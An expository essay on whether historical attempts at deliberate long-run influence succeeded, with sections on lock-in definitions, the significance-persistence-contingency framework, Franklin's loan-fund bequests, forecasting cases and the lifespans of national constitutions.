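# What the Historical Record Implies About Deliberate Long-Run Influence and Lock-In

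## What deliberate long-run influence is and how it can be measured

Deliberate long-run influence is a lasting, intended effect on people living generations or more after the act. Donors who leave money to a city for two centuries attempt it, as do drafters of constitutions, founders of religious orders and revolutionaries who expect violence to lead to a classless society. Much of the recent interest in such attempts comes from debate over longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should weigh heavily, or most heavily, in what we do now. Longtermists need to know whether anyone can steer the far future on purpose, and history is the obvious place to look for evidence.

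Writers disagree about how often attempts to shape the distant future have succeeded. *The Base Rate of Longtermism Is Bad*, a 2022 essay from the blog Cold Button Issues, concludes that they mostly failed, with religions as the most likely exception. Readers replied with examples of success, including the US Constitution, and one objected that nobody has drawn a representative sample of such attempts. Others think past failures are a poor guide to the future. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human, could remove many of the causes that brought down past regimes.

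Some of this disagreement arises because people judge track records by different measures. The blogger looks at the size of the effect, and counts Benjamin Franklin's 200-year bequest as a failure because the college it mostly paid for was trivial beside the rest of his life's work. The reader who cites the Constitution looks at survival, and counts it as a success because the democracy it set up has lasted.

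### Vehicles, drift, backfire and washing out

*The Case for Strong Longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) defends a demanding version of longtermism. It argues that in the most important decisions people face today, every option that is near-best overall is also near-best for the far future, which Greaves and MacAskill suggest starts about a hundred years from now, and delivers much larger benefits there than in the near future. The claim is about value *ex ante*, judged on the information available at the time of the decision. A run of past successes due to luck would therefore do little to support it, and a run of failures due to bad luck would not necessarily refute it.

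An aim outlives its author only if something carries it. This vehicle can be a text, a fund, an office, an institution, or perhaps an AI system. Persistence is how long an effect lasts once someone has brought it about, which may differ from how long the vehicle lasts. For example, a law school's graduates can keep filling the courts after the school closes.

Drift is the gradual departure of a vehicle from its founders' aim while the vehicle itself survives. Backfire is an outcome opposed to the founders' aim and caused by their own attempt. The Ford family, successful capitalists, set up the Ford Foundation, which later moved so far left that family members distanced themselves from it. Cold Button Issues concludes that the foundation backfired from its creators' perspective. The move itself was drift, however, and became backfire only to the extent that the family's endowment paid for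 things the family opposed. Drift and backfire can also occur separately, since a charity can drift into harmless irrelevance and a revolutionary party can cause a famine by holding to its doctrine for decades.

Washing out is the fading or cancelling of an act's *expected* effects as the time horizon lengthens. Webb (2021), in *Formalising the "washing out hypothesis"*, describes a tradeoff in which the stakes may grow as we look further ahead, while our ability to predict declines. If prediction gets worse quickly enough, the near-term consequences determine what we ought to do. Schwitzgebel, in *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism*, defends a stronger thesis under a similar name, denying that we can justifiably expect any action now open to us to do non-negligible good a billion years on. An act whose expected effects wash out may still change the far future. Greaves and MacAskill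 reject outright the claim that acts have no lasting effects, since even a trivial act may redirect later events, but a planner can't make use of effects that nobody could foresee.

Greaves and MacAskill accept that washing out happens in some decisions, but argue that it can be avoided through "persistent states", conditions of the world that are likely to last extremely long once entered. If the world could still enter any of several such states, and they differ in value, someone who can change their probabilities now has an effect that lasts as long as the resulting state. Human extinction is their clearest example.

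### Two definitions of lock-in

When the world settles in this way, it is usually called lock-in. In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) uses the term to classify existential catastrophes, the events that destroy humanity's long-term potential. We might get locked into a world without humans, a world without civilisation, or a world where civilisation survives in a terrible form. Finnveden and colleagues quote his general description that lock-in happens when key aspects of a civilisation's future are "almost impossible to change".

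Finnveden and colleagues prefer to define lock-in by uncertainty. A feature of the world locks in at a given time if there is notable uncertainty before then about how it will turn out in the long run, and much less afterwards, with far fewer possibilities keeping a non-trivial probability. The probabilities are those of an observer who has watched millions of civilisations like ours but still cannot predict such things as the weather or the DNA of people not yet born. Value lock-in is the special case where the feature is the values held by powerful actors. Many sets of values could have prevailed before lock-in, but afterwards only a few can, and hardly any powerful actor is ever likely to adopt a set outside those few.

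The two definitions differ on rulers who could change course but never will. A government might keep a harsh social order going for a million years because it likes it. This clearly counts as lock-in under the uncertainty definition. Whether the order is "almost impossible to change", in Ord's wording, depends on whose options count, because the subjects cannot change it but the rulers could do so tomorrow. The answer is even less clear if the officials are AI systems that someone built to dislike certain changes. *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, treats rulers of this kind as a central case of what people fear from lock-in.

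That definition also covers cases where society keeps changing. Forethought imagines either the United States or China becoming the sole dominant power after superintelligent AI arrives. In both cases, the system of government might later change beyond recognition, but which country won could still shape everything that followed.

Finnveden and colleagues admit that dropping "impossible" has a drawback. Their definition does not distinguish a dictator who freezes his first guess about the good society from a people who have reflected for centuries, remain open to argument and are simply unlikely to change their minds. That distinction matters to anyone worried about lost options, and Ord's phrase comes closer to it. The terms are also vague. Nobody has said how much uncertainty is "notable" or how large a drop is "significant", and Forethought concludes that no sharp line divides lock-in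 from ordinary dependence on earlier events.

The uncertainty definition is still better for reading history, partly because it is harder to satisfy. For example, an unamendable clause in a country's constitution narrows the long-run possibilities very little if a well-informed observer at the signing would have given the state poor odds of lasting three centuries. Someone who applied Ord's phrase to a single country might still call that clause a lock-in.

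### Significance, persistence and contingency

Lock-in concerns how far the possibilities narrow, not how much good or harm a particular person did by acting. The standard way to measure the latter is to multiply three factors, which are significance, persistence and contingency. *Visualizations of the significance - persistence - contingency framework* (Jakob, 2022) explains the first two with a choice facing the city of Oslo, which can buy flu vaccines for everyone or snow sculptures for the parks. Both matter for one winter, but the vaccines matter more, so they have greater significance. Stone sculptures would be less pretty than snow ones but would last longer, so they have greater persistence. Contingency is the extent to which the result would not have come about without the act.

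MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022), in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*, make this exact. Take some feature of the world and an event that affects it. Let *V* be the total value the feature contributes and *T* how long it lasts, both given that the event happens. Let Δ*V* and Δ*T* be the differences the event makes to each, compared with what would have happened otherwise. Then:

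- significance = Δ*V* / Δ*T*
- persistence = *T*
- contingency = Δ*T* / *T*

Multiply the three, and *T* and Δ*T* cancel to leave Δ*V*, the value that the event added.

Suppose a merchant endows a free school that lasts 500 years and is worth 10 units of value a year to her town. If she had kept the money, the town council would have opened an equally good school five years later, and it would have closed in the same year as hers. Her brother opens a dispensary, also worth 10 units a year. It closes after 20 years, but nobody else would have opened one.

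| | Years with the founder | Years without the founder | Significance | Persistence | Contingency | Value added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School, if the council's would have lasted as long | 500 | 495 | 10 | 500 | 0.01 | 50 |
| Dispensary | 20 | 0 | 10 | 20 | 1 | 200 |
| School, if the council's would have closed in year 250 | 500 | 245 | 10 | 500 | 0.51 | 2,550 |

A historian who multiplied the school's age by its yearly worth would credit the merchant with 5,000 units, but she added only 50. The dispensary, now forgotten, was worth four times as much as her contribution. The last row changes only one assumption, about a school that never existed, and the merchant's contribution rises 51-fold. Any attempt to score the historical record is weakest on contingency, which depends on what would have happened otherwise. Nobody can observe that, whereas significance and persistence leave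 evidence.

These measures can also mislead when a founder changes how good an institution is. Suppose the merchant's school was slightly better than the council's would have been, worth 12 units a year against 10, with the dates as in the first row. She has then added 6,000 − 4,950 = 1,050 units. But Δ*T* is still only five years, so significance comes out at 210 units a year for a school worth 12, which is arithmetically correct but useless. MacAskill and colleagues warn that their definitions are most intuitive when the main effect of an act is to make something last longer, and they sketch an alternative for other cases. It defines significance as the plain average, *V*/*T*, and contingency as Δ*V*/*V*. The school then scores 12 × 500 × 0.175, which is again 1,050, and each factor now has a sensible meaning. The alternative suits founders who shaped the character of an institution that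 would have existed anyway, and there may be many of them.

Averaging persistence and contingency separately can also give the wrong expected value when they are uncertain. Suppose a donor thinks her foundation is equally likely to turn out like the school in the first row or like the dispensary. The expected value added is the average of 50 and 200, or 125. If she instead averages persistence (260 years) and contingency (0.505) separately, then multiplies the two averages together and by 10, she gets about 1,313, roughly ten times too much. MacAskill and colleagues explain that the expectation of a product does not usually equal the product of the expectations. They therefore define contingency as the change in expected duration divided by expected duration, which here is 12.5/260 and gives the correct value of 125.

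Mistaking an institution's durability for its founder's influence could easily be common. Steady demand for schools keeps a merchant's school open for centuries, but the same demand would probably have produced a school without the merchant. Where that pattern holds, the institutions that last longest will tend to be among those most likely to have arisen without their founders, so judging founders by the age of their institutions will overstate their influence.

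### Four separate questions about any attempt

The formula does not include the founder's intentions. It measures value by whatever standard the user chooses, and an act that makes things worse gets a negative number. It also does not determine which feature to track. If trustees start charging fees in year 60, "the town has a school" persists for 500 years and "the town has a free school" for 60. Judging an attempt at deliberate influence therefore requires answering four questions, and a yes to one does not imply a yes to the others.

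Whether the vehicle survived is the easiest thing to check, which is probably why lists of long-lived institutions so often stand in for lists of successes. But an effort can succeed without its vehicle surviving. Forethought recounts that Pope Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, ran from 1209 to 1229 and killed about 200,000 of them, and that the sect had vanished from Europe by 1350, more than a century after the crusade ended.

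Whether an organization has kept its aim can be ambiguous, because it may still follow the stated aim after the purpose behind it has gone. Jakob cites MacAskill's example, in *What We Owe the Future*, of Scotscare, a charity for Scots in London, who were poor and faced discrimination when it began. That is no longer true, but the charity still cannot help anyone else. It would be odd to call this drift, since the problem is that the charity's aim did not change.

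Contingency is whether the attempt at influence made a difference to the outcome. The Cathar case is uncertain here, because the sect might have dwindled without a crusade.

Whether a founder could have predicted their lasting influence depends on how specific the prediction must be. Effective Thesis, an organisation that helps students choose research topics, lists as an open problem whether events with lasting effects were predictable at the time. Forethought suggests that the American Founders may turn out to have steered the very long run, if the United States builds superintelligence first and AI systems then enforce institutions based on the Founders' liberal ideas. Nobody in 1787 could have foreseen that route. The Founders could reasonably have expected that writing their principles into a constitution would help those principles last, though it is debatable whether that counts as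 prediction.

Foresight also does not require that success was likely. A donor who estimates that her foundation has a one-in-a-hundred chance of doing enormous good has made a forecast, and the foundation's collapse would not refute it. Testing the forecast would require knowing what happened to a great many similar foundations.

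## How often long-run aims were realized, drifted or backfired

Nobody has followed a large number of such foundations, so people argue about the record from a few famous cases. The blog post *The Base Rate of Longtermism Is Bad* uses Franklin's bequest, perpetual foundations, communism and religion. It accepts that future people matter as much as we do, but argues that building a movement around longtermism, or acting for the sake of the distant future at all, is likely to backfire because earlier attempts mostly disappointed or did harm.

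Franklin's bequest is the disappointing case. One blogger suggests that he could have better spent the money on his health, a few more experiments or another party, since an ambassador's parties strengthen alliances.

Perpetual foundations spend so little of their capital each year that it never runs out, which in effect treats people in every future year as equally deserving. But later trustees may pursue aims the founders would have hated, as happened at the Ford Foundation within a few decades. The Ford and Rockefeller foundations helped fund the Green Revolution, which spread high-yielding crops through poor countries, but they did so when both were fairly young.

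The attempt to achieve communism was a disaster. Many communist thinkers accepted a long and bloody transition as necessary for a classless society, and the blogger thinks the attempt plausibly killed nearly 100 million people. When a plan's harms come first and are that extreme, the forecast of later benefits has to be very accurate for the plan to do more good than harm.

Religions are the exception, because several have shaped the decisions of billions of people over centuries or millennia. The blogger doubts that a secular movement can copy them, since such a movement offers no afterlife and much less community.

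The blogger concludes that the people who made their descendants better off were mostly trying to help their peers, their children or perhaps their grandchildren, and argues that we should therefore focus on the next few generations. Work on pandemics, nuclear weapons and AI could still continue, since all of them threaten people alive today.

### The replies

Several readers answered that the list leaves out reformers who also meant to help posterity. Lincoln reportedly argued that abolishing slavery by constitutional amendment would settle the fate of "unborn millions to come". The preamble to the US Constitution mentions posterity, and Kennedy appealed to future generations before the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit nuclear tests. The blogger replied that the list should include only people who made the far future their primary aim, because it would otherwise include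 everyone who added a mention of future generations to a case for helping the living.

This rule is reasonable, but the blogger's own cases don't meet it. One reader pointed out that revolutionaries have usually expected the benefits within a generation or two. The blogger correctly answered that Marx and many of his followers had a theory of how history would unfold, but that doesn't mean they cared mainly about distant generations. Perpetual foundations also spend much of their money on people alive at the time of the grants. Applying the rule strictly leaves little besides Franklin, while a version loose enough to include the communists would also have to include Lincoln and the drafters of the Constitution. Either way, the list doesn't show that such attempts mostly fail.

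The reformers' success is weaker evidence for longtermism than it may seem. The Thirteenth Amendment freed people who were alive in 1865, and a congressman who cared only about them had reason enough to vote for it. Cases like this suggest that a deliberate act can have lasting effects, but they don't show that people choose better when they look centuries ahead than when they consider only the nearer future.

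Another reader defended perpetual foundations by saying that their advocates already expect 90% or even 99% of them to achieve next to nothing. They hope a rare success will be large enough to make up for all the failures. Suppose one long-run attempt in 100 succeeds on that scale. A random dozen would then contain no success 89% of the time (0.99¹² ≈ 0.89), so a dozen failures would hardly count against the theory. We would need about 300 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing even one success. The blogger's list is far too short to refute such a claim.

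The historical record is also too short to show that rare successes make up for the many failures. A third reader objected that we can't keep treating each failed foundation as consistent with that theory. Start-up investors can point to companies whose returns covered the losses on all the others, but nobody in the discussion named a perpetual foundation whose success made up for the rest. If 99 attempts in 100 achieve nothing, the remaining one has to be worth more than 100 times the average cost of an attempt, and it is easy to imagine a success that large without having to give an example.

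The same defender argued that we should divide results by effort. He guessed that people with nearer aims were responsible for at least 99% of all improvements to the world, but also for at least 99.9% of all the work. If those figures were exact, long-run projects produced 1% of the improvement with 0.1% of the work, or about ten times as much per unit of work as projects with nearer aims. But his guess is also consistent with long-run projects having produced only 0.01% of the improvement with that same 0.1% of the work, or about a tenth as much per unit. Nobody has measured either share. Dividing by effort is still right, and it counts against the blogger's verdict on Franklin, which compares what £2,000 achieved with what Franklin achieved in a lifetime.

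### Franklin's loan funds

Franklin was 83 when he added the £2,000 bequest in a codicil dated 23 June 1789, ten months before he died (*Franklin's Will*). His original will had left the money for making the Schuylkill River navigable, but he cancelled that plan after learning that such a sum would do little towards the work.

Franklin got the idea for the new plan from a French mathematician, according to the Philadelphia newspaper columnist DeLeon (1993). The mathematician had mocked American optimism with a story about a man who leaves a small sum to gather interest for 500 years. Franklin thanked the mathematician for the suggestion.

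Boston and Philadelphia were to receive £1,000 each and lend it at 5% a year, in amounts of £15 to £60, to married craftsmen under 25 who had completed an apprenticeship in the town. Two friends had lent Franklin the money to open his own printing shop, and he thought good apprentices made good citizens. Two respectable citizens had to guarantee each loan. The borrower would repay a tenth of the principal every year with the interest, and the unpaid managers would lend it out again.

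If every pound earns 5% and is immediately lent again, £1,000 becomes £1,000 × 1.05¹⁰⁰ after a century, or about £131,500. Franklin wrote £131,000. The managers would then spend £100,000 on public works and keep lending the other £31,000. Multiplying £31,000 by 131 gives £4,061,000 after 200 years, the sum in the codicil. Franklin left £1,061,000 of it to the city and £3 million to the state, for whatever uses they chose.

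The calculation assumes that nobody defaults, that no money lies idle and that enough young craftsmen will always want to borrow. All three assumptions failed within fifty years.

The scheme started well in Boston, with 22 applicants from 14 trades in the first month, according to Appalachian State University's *Additional Info on Problems in Boston and Philadelphia*. But as factories spread, fewer young men served apprenticeships or planned to open their own shops. The fund's treasurer reported in 1836 that it had made 91 loans since 1811, and that sureties had repaid at least 50 of them in whole or in part. Sureties became hard to find. The Supreme Judicial Court of Massachusetts, in *Franklin Foundation v. Attorney General* (1960), found that less than 6% of the fund was on loan by 1836 and less than 1% by 1866. The managers made no loans to craftsmen after 1886.

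The managers of Franklin's Boston fund put its idle money into a life insurance company, where it earned about 5⅓% in the 1830s, slightly more than a craftsman would have paid in interest. The fund grew well largely because they had stopped making the loans Franklin asked for.

Philadelphia kept lending money from Franklin's bequest but was bad at collecting repayments. In 1837, a committee of the city's Common Council found that 109 of the fund's 112 current borrowers had broken the terms. Nineteen had never paid anything, and some of the accounts had been open for 34 years. The fund would have been worth nearly $40,000 if the city had followed the will. Even if every borrower had paid up, which the committee thought hopeless, it would have been worth only $23,627. Schwartz (2009), in *Ben Franklin's Gift That Keeps on Giving*, considers the bequests a triumph, but he also says that officials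 diverted large sums to cover Philadelphia's public debt.

The dollar targets below use the rate at which Boston received its money, $4,444.44 for £1,000.

| | Boston | Philadelphia |
|---|---|---|
| Projected after 100 years | $582,000 | $582,000 |
| Reached | $391,000 (67%) | about $100,000 (17%) |
| Projected after 200 years | $18.0 million | $18.0 million |
| Reached | $4.65 million (26%) | $2.26 million (13%) |

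Boston's money grew by about 4.6% a year, less than half a percentage point below Franklin's assumption, but compounded over a century that small difference left the city a third short of its first target.

Philadelphia's fund ended up smaller than Boston's mostly because of its first hundred years. According to *What "Miracle of Compound Interest"?*, the fund stood at $172,350 in 1907, and $133,076 of that went to the Franklin Institute, the city's centre for science education. The remaining $39,000 or so grew by nearly 5% a year until 1993. Boston had about $102,000 left after its payout in 1894, and that grew by roughly 4% a year. DeLeon reports that Philadelphia's loans in the fund's last fifty years were mostly home mortgages. Lending to individuals, which had gone badly before 1837, therefore seems to have worked well enough later.

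### What the money paid for

Franklin's heirs sued for the money in both cities in 1890 and lost. Boston had planned to use its first payout to clear the debt on a new park, but the lawsuit delayed the money so long that the city paid with other funds. The managers then proposed a trade school as the natural successor to apprenticeship. Further disputes followed over who should manage the fund. Franklin had appointed Boston's selectmen, but that office disappeared when the town became a city in 1822, and aldermen took their place. In 1904 a court removed the aldermen and appointed new managers. The industrialist Andrew Carnegie, who revered Franklin, matched the fund's contribution, and the school opened in 1908. Schwartz says it had taught more than 85,000 students a century later.

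The fund started lending again in its second century, but to different borrowers, including medical students (Nealon 1993, *Boston Globe*). The school was short of money, and in 1958 the state legislature tried to end the trust early and give the school the balance. The Supreme Judicial Court of Massachusetts refused to allow this in 1960. It held that the end of the loans to craftsmen was no reason to break up the trust, because Franklin had also wanted to make large gifts to later generations. In *Franklin Foundation v. Attorney General* (1993), the court ruled that the trust had expired on 30 June 1991 and that the city and state should decide what to do with the money. The legislature then gave it to the school after all. This respected Franklin's terms, since he had left the choice to the city and state.

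DeLeon recalls that Philadelphia's mayor proposed using Benjamin Franklin's bequest for a celebration in 1990 with the entertainers Ben Vereen and Aretha Franklin. A court instead directed most of the money towards helping high-school graduates enter trades, crafts and applied sciences. The Franklin Institute records in *Benjamin Franklin's Donor Story* that a second gift of $850,000 went towards an expansion that included an IMAX cinema.

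Both funds lasted the full 200 years despite several attempts to break them up. They drifted from their original aim, but there is no sign that they backfired. Boston stopped lending to craftsmen but paid for technical education, which is close to the purpose behind the loans. Philadelphia kept lending, but eventually to home buyers. Yenawine (1995), in *Benjamin Franklin's Legacy of Virtue*, judges that the funds failed to promote the value of industry, because neither city kept the money on loan to tradesmen as Franklin intended.

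The bequests' effect is harder to judge. Schwartz names a bricklayer who borrowed $100 in 1808 and became mayor of Boston, and a silversmith who came to lead one of Philadelphia's councils. But the funds made hundreds of loans, and any group of several hundred ambitious tradesmen might have produced two politicians without them. The Boston school probably owes its start to the bequest, which also attracted Carnegie's money, though the city might have built something similar a few years later. Philadelphia's payout only enlarged an existing institution, the Franklin Institute, which was founded in 1824.

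Franklin badly misjudged the sums and did not anticipate the decline of apprenticeship. He expected trouble, though, and admitted that he might have flattered himself with "a vain fancy". He also let people who would know more than he did decide the final uses of the money, and that part of the plan worked.

The smallest of Franklin's three long-run bequests, which people rarely mention, was the most complete success. He left £100 to Boston's free schools, to be invested "for ever" so that the interest could buy silver medals for good pupils. *Ben's Life and Will*, from Appalachian State University, reports that schools first awarded the medals in 1793 and still do.

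### Planning a few decades ahead

Franklin was trying to see two centuries ahead, and people might do better over shorter periods. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, asked Jonah Sinick to examine past cases to learn how well people can plan for events several decades away. MIRI published his findings after he had examined only a few cases, and warned that they supported no confident conclusions.

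Sinick's most instructive case is Svante Arrhenius, the Swedish scientist who worked out more than a century ago how Earth's temperature depends on carbon dioxide. Climate scientists still use his equation. But Arrhenius greatly underestimated how fast people would burn fossil fuels, and he thought warming would benefit humanity. If governments had believed him and burned more coal for humanitarian reasons, they would probably have done harm, even though he understood the mechanism well.

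Norbert Wiener, a mathematician who died in 1964, expected automation to make low-skilled workers unemployable and cause a crisis far worse than the Great Depression. Nearly fifty years after his death, this had mostly not happened, although MIRI allows that it still might. Sinick thought Wiener relied too heavily on one big idea and did not change his mind much as evidence came in.

Sinick thought *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 study of population and resources, was a failed prophecy of doom until he read it. He found that it predicted society would probably collapse by 2100 *if* resource use kept growing exponentially, and that it carefully discussed whether other resources could replace those that ran out. Many of its critics and defenders had misrepresented it. Anyone who scores historical forecasts from memory or from other people's summaries may misjudge them in the same way.

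Sinick learned little from most of the other cases. Leo Szilard arranged in 1936 to keep his patent on the nuclear chain reaction secret from the Nazis, but Sinick thought the danger was too obvious for this to count as impressive foresight. Cold War planners aimed for victory decades ahead, but he could not connect their plans with how the war ended. He thought it would take many hours of research just to establish whether China's one-child policy had done more good than harm.

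An Indian think tank may have been the kind of rare, huge success that defenders of perpetual foundations need. The Ford Foundation set it up about ten years before India's 1991 financial crisis. The economist Lant Pritchett said that it had influenced most of the key officials who steered the country's recovery, and he put the difference to the economy in the trillions of dollars. Sinick could find nobody who could confirm the story. If it is true, anyone evaluating the think tank in 1990 would have judged it a failure, because it had seemed to have no impact before the crisis.

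### Twelve attempts scored

The table below compares twelve attempts on the same four questions. The answers about Franklin rest on wills, accounts and court records. Many of the others rest on little more than assertions by the blogger and the readers, and specialists would dispute several of them.

| Attempt | Did the vehicle survive? | Did it keep its aim? | Did the attempt make the difference? | Could its makers have foreseen the result? |
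|---|---|---|---|---|
| Franklin's Boston fund | Yes, all 200 years | Partly: loans to craftsmen ended in 1886, but both payouts happened | Probably, for the school's start | Partly |
| Franklin's Philadelphia fund | Yes, all 200 years | Partly: loans continued, later mostly as mortgages | Unclear | Partly |
| Franklin's school medals | Yes | Yes | Yes, but the effect is small | Yes |
| Ford Foundation | Yes | No, in the family's view | Probably | No |
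| Communist revolutions | In a few countries | No classless society appeared | Yes, for much of the harm | They forecast the opposite |
| Major religions | Yes, for centuries or millennia | Disputed | Probably, and on a vast scale | Unclear |
| US Constitution | Yes | Disputed | Disputed | Partly |
| Lincoln's amendment abolishing slavery | Yes | Largely | Disputed: abolition might have come later anyway | Yes |
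| Limits on nuclear tests and weapons | Partly | Largely, so far | Disputed | Too early to tell |
| China's one-child policy | No | No: the state now encourages births | Unclear | Unclear |
| Ford-funded think tank in India | Unclear | Unclear | Perhaps enormously, but unconfirmed | Unclear |
| Crusade against the Cathars | No, it ended in 1229 | Yes: the sect later vanished | Unclear | Plausibly |

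This list is illustrative. The attempts are on it because somebody found them useful in an argument or because good records exist, so the share of yeses doesn't measure how often such attempts succeed. Replacing the medals with another failed revolution, for example, would lower that share.

Contingency is again the weakest point: for most of the larger cases, the answer on whether the attempt made the difference is a guess.

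### Survivorship bias

Even an honestly compiled list of long-lived institutions would mislead, because some institutions last a long time by chance. Suppose 10,000 institutions start in the same year and each has a 1% chance of failing in any year, independently of the others. Their expected lifespan is 100 years, but about 66 of them (10,000 × 0.99⁵⁰⁰) will still exist after 500 years, even though they were no sturdier than the ones that failed.

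A historian who studied only those 66 might well credit their survival to a trait many of them shared, such as strict rules or a large endowment, without being able to tell whether it had helped. She would also need to know how common the trait was among the original 10,000 institutions. If 1,000 of them had strict rules, and the rules cut their yearly failure rate to 0.2%, about 367 of those would last 500 years, compared with about 59 of the other 9,000, so 86% of the survivors would have strict rules. She would expect to see the same percentage if the rules did nothing but 86% of all the institutions had started with them.

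The historical record can also exaggerate failure, because a revolution that kills millions is more likely to appear in textbooks than a parish that has spent an old bequest on its bridge for 300 years. A founder's fame also affects which cases we know about. We know about Franklin's funds partly because they lasted and partly because he was famous. If an obscure Boston baker had left £50 on similar terms in 1790 and the town had lost it by 1810, probably no one would be discussing the case now.

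### What a proper sample would need

In response to a reader's counterexamples, the blogger tentatively suggested coding political parties' manifestos for how much attention they gave to the long-term future and rating how the parties did in office. One advantage of this method is that the parties stated their aims before anyone knew the results. But success in office is a short-run measure, and few parties write manifestos for people living 200 years from now.

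Wills would be a better place to start. Researchers could take every charitable bequest that the courts of Boston and Philadelphia recorded between, say, 1780 and 1800, and keep those whose donors asked for effects at least a century later. These would include Franklin's bequests and those of obscure donors. The researchers would have to set the inclusion rule in advance, including whether helping distant generations had to be the donor's main aim, since much of the dispute over Lincoln and the communists is about that question. They would then trace each gift until it ended, however early that was. Ideally, one group would record what each donor wanted without knowing the outcome, and another would judge whether the donor achieved it.

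To estimate contingency, researchers would also need a comparison group. They could compare delayed gifts with gifts from the same years that donors told their executors to spend at once, to see whether waiting achieved more per pound. Comparing narrow successes with near misses, such as bequests that a town almost refused or constitutional amendments that failed by a few votes, would give some idea of what would have happened otherwise.

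Finally, the researchers would have to measure how much each attempt achieved, since just counting successes would give a school medal the same weight as a world religion. Sample size matters most here, because if one attempt in 1,000 produced most of the total benefit, they would need about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of including at least one such attempt.

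## Fixed rules and adaptable missions compared

Franklin gave the managers of his loan funds fixed rules about whom to lend to, how much to lend and what interest to charge. The Fords gave their foundation's trustees an adaptable mission. Under its 1936 charter, the trustees only had to spend the money on scientific, educational and charitable purposes for the public welfare. Most institutions mix fixed rules with an adaptable mission, and the mixture affects both how long an institution lasts and how long it keeps serving its founders' aim.

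### How a fixed rule carries an aim

A fixed rule starts with a text that sets out what later people must do. The founder then makes the text hard to change, for example by requiring a large majority or by making a gift irrevocable. Enforcers have to stop people who break the rule, and interpreters have to decide what it means in cases the founder never considered.

Enforcement is the hardest part to arrange, especially for a constitution, because the government that might break it also commands the army. Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2007) argue in *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* that a written text helps people resist together. Someone who defies an overreaching president alone will probably suffer for nothing, so she needs to expect others to join her. If the constitution limits presidents to one term, everyone can tell when a president has overstayed, and everyone knows that the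 others can tell too. A president who expects resistance may leave on time. This works only where people respect the text, and Elkins and colleagues think Mexicans' respect for their 1917 constitution explains why its one-term limit has survived.

Fixed rules fail through repeal, neglect, reinterpretation or obsolescence. Repeal can be abrupt, as in 1937, when President Getúlio Vargas voided and replaced Brazil's 1934 constitution because it would have prevented him from winning another term in 1938. An example of neglect is Franklin's will, which still called for loans to young craftsmen after 1886, though Boston's managers no longer made any. Judges or officials can also reinterpret a rule, giving the old words a new effect. Some people hope that AI systems could one day interpret founding texts more faithfully, but so far the interpreters have been people with interests of their own. A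 rule can become obsolete even while everyone obeys it. Germany's 1871 constitution devoted 11 of its 78 articles to railways and the telegraph, and officials could have followed all 11 long after they had stopped mattering.

Making repeal harder can make the other failures more likely. People who can't lawfully change an outdated rule have more reason to ignore it or to look for a judge who will read it generously.

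### How an adaptable mission carries an aim

The founder of an adaptable mission states a broad purpose, chooses the first trustees, and lets them choose their successors and revise everything else. Whether the purpose lasts depends mainly on the trustees' judgement. If the original problem disappears or a better method turns up, they can respond without a court's permission.

The same freedom allows drift. A purpose broad enough to stay relevant for centuries is usually broad enough to cover projects the founder would have hated. Trustees also tend to appoint people they admire, who may care about slightly different things. Suppose each new board keeps 95% of the previous board's priorities. After ten changes of board, only about 60% of the original priorities remain (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60), even though no board has done anything that would have shocked the one before it. Because no board has broken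 a rule, descendants of the founder who object have no grounds to sue.

The typical result is an institution that outlasts its original aim. It still has money, staff who want to keep their jobs, and a purpose broad enough to cover whatever they now do.

### How long constitutions last

The best evidence on the survival of written rules comes from national constitutions. Elkins and colleagues tried to record every constitution of every independent state from 1789 to 2006, and counted 792. By 2006, politicians had replaced 518 and formally suspended another 82, leaving 192 in force. The researchers classified a change as an amendment if politicians followed the constitution's own amendment procedure, and as a replacement if they did not. By this test, the US Constitution replaced the Articles of Confederation because its drafters ignored the procedure in the Articles.

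They then fitted an event-history model, which estimates the risk that a constitution ends in a given year if it has lasted until then. The model relates that risk to events such as coups and lost wars, to features of the country, and to the design of the text. It also includes constitutions still in force, counting each as having lasted at least as long as its present age. Leaving them out would make the estimated lifespans too short.

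National constitutions lasted 17 years on average, and half had ended by age 18. A later book, *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, puts that age at 19. Constitutions lasted an average of 32 years in Western Europe, about 12 in Latin America and 10 in Africa. According to The Local's *Norway's constitution beats US rival* (2014), Ginsburg and Melton found that only 14 of about 900 national constitutions had ever reached their hundredth year. They attributed the 200-year survival of Norway's constitution to how easy it is to change.

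In the larger dataset, constitutions that were easier to amend also tended to last longer. The researchers scored ease of amendment by estimating how much each kind of amendment procedure affected the rate of amendment, with other factors held equal. They didn't just count amendments, because the same political pressures might cause both amendments and replacements. A constitution that scored one standard deviation above average had a 70% chance of lasting 50 years, compared with 13% for one that scored a standard deviation below. Letting courts review laws against the constitution cut its yearly risk of ending by about 43%, perhaps because judges could then update its meaning.

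The results on inclusion were weaker. Approval by referendum or by an elected convention helped constitutions last in democracies but not in dictatorships, where a referendum confers little legitimacy. The researchers had no direct measure of who took part in the drafting, and the indirect measures they used showed little effect.

In *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton found that longer constitutions were somewhat more durable than shorter ones. They therefore list detail, along with flexibility and inclusion, among the features that help a constitution endure. They had expected shorter constitutions to last longer, because a text with fewer commitments has fewer that can go out of date.

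The finding about amendment needs care because countries didn't get their amendment procedures at random. In *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?* (2014), Ginsburg and Melton themselves found that a country's "amendment culture", measured by how often it had amended its previous constitution, predicted constitutional change better than its amendment rule did. Norwegians may be used to settling disputes within the rules, in which case another country could copy their procedure without getting their stability. *Replacing and Amending Constitutions*, a study of Latin America, does support the broader idea. It argues that replacement is more likely when politicians can't adapt a constitution by amendment or judicial interpretation, and also when crises are frequent or the constitution concentrates power.

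### Why survival does not show fidelity

A constitution can survive without doing what its drafters wanted, and these studies measure only survival. Elkins and colleagues think flexible constitutions last because an ambitious president can get what he wants by amending the text, and so has no need to destroy it. But such an amendment can also defeat the drafters' purpose. In the 1990s and early 2000s, presidents of Brazil, Argentina and Colombia secured amendments that relaxed their term limits. Their constitutions count as having survived, while the one that Vargas abolished in Brazil in 1937 counts as having ended. A drafter who mainly wanted to stop presidents from staying in office would have failed in all four cases.

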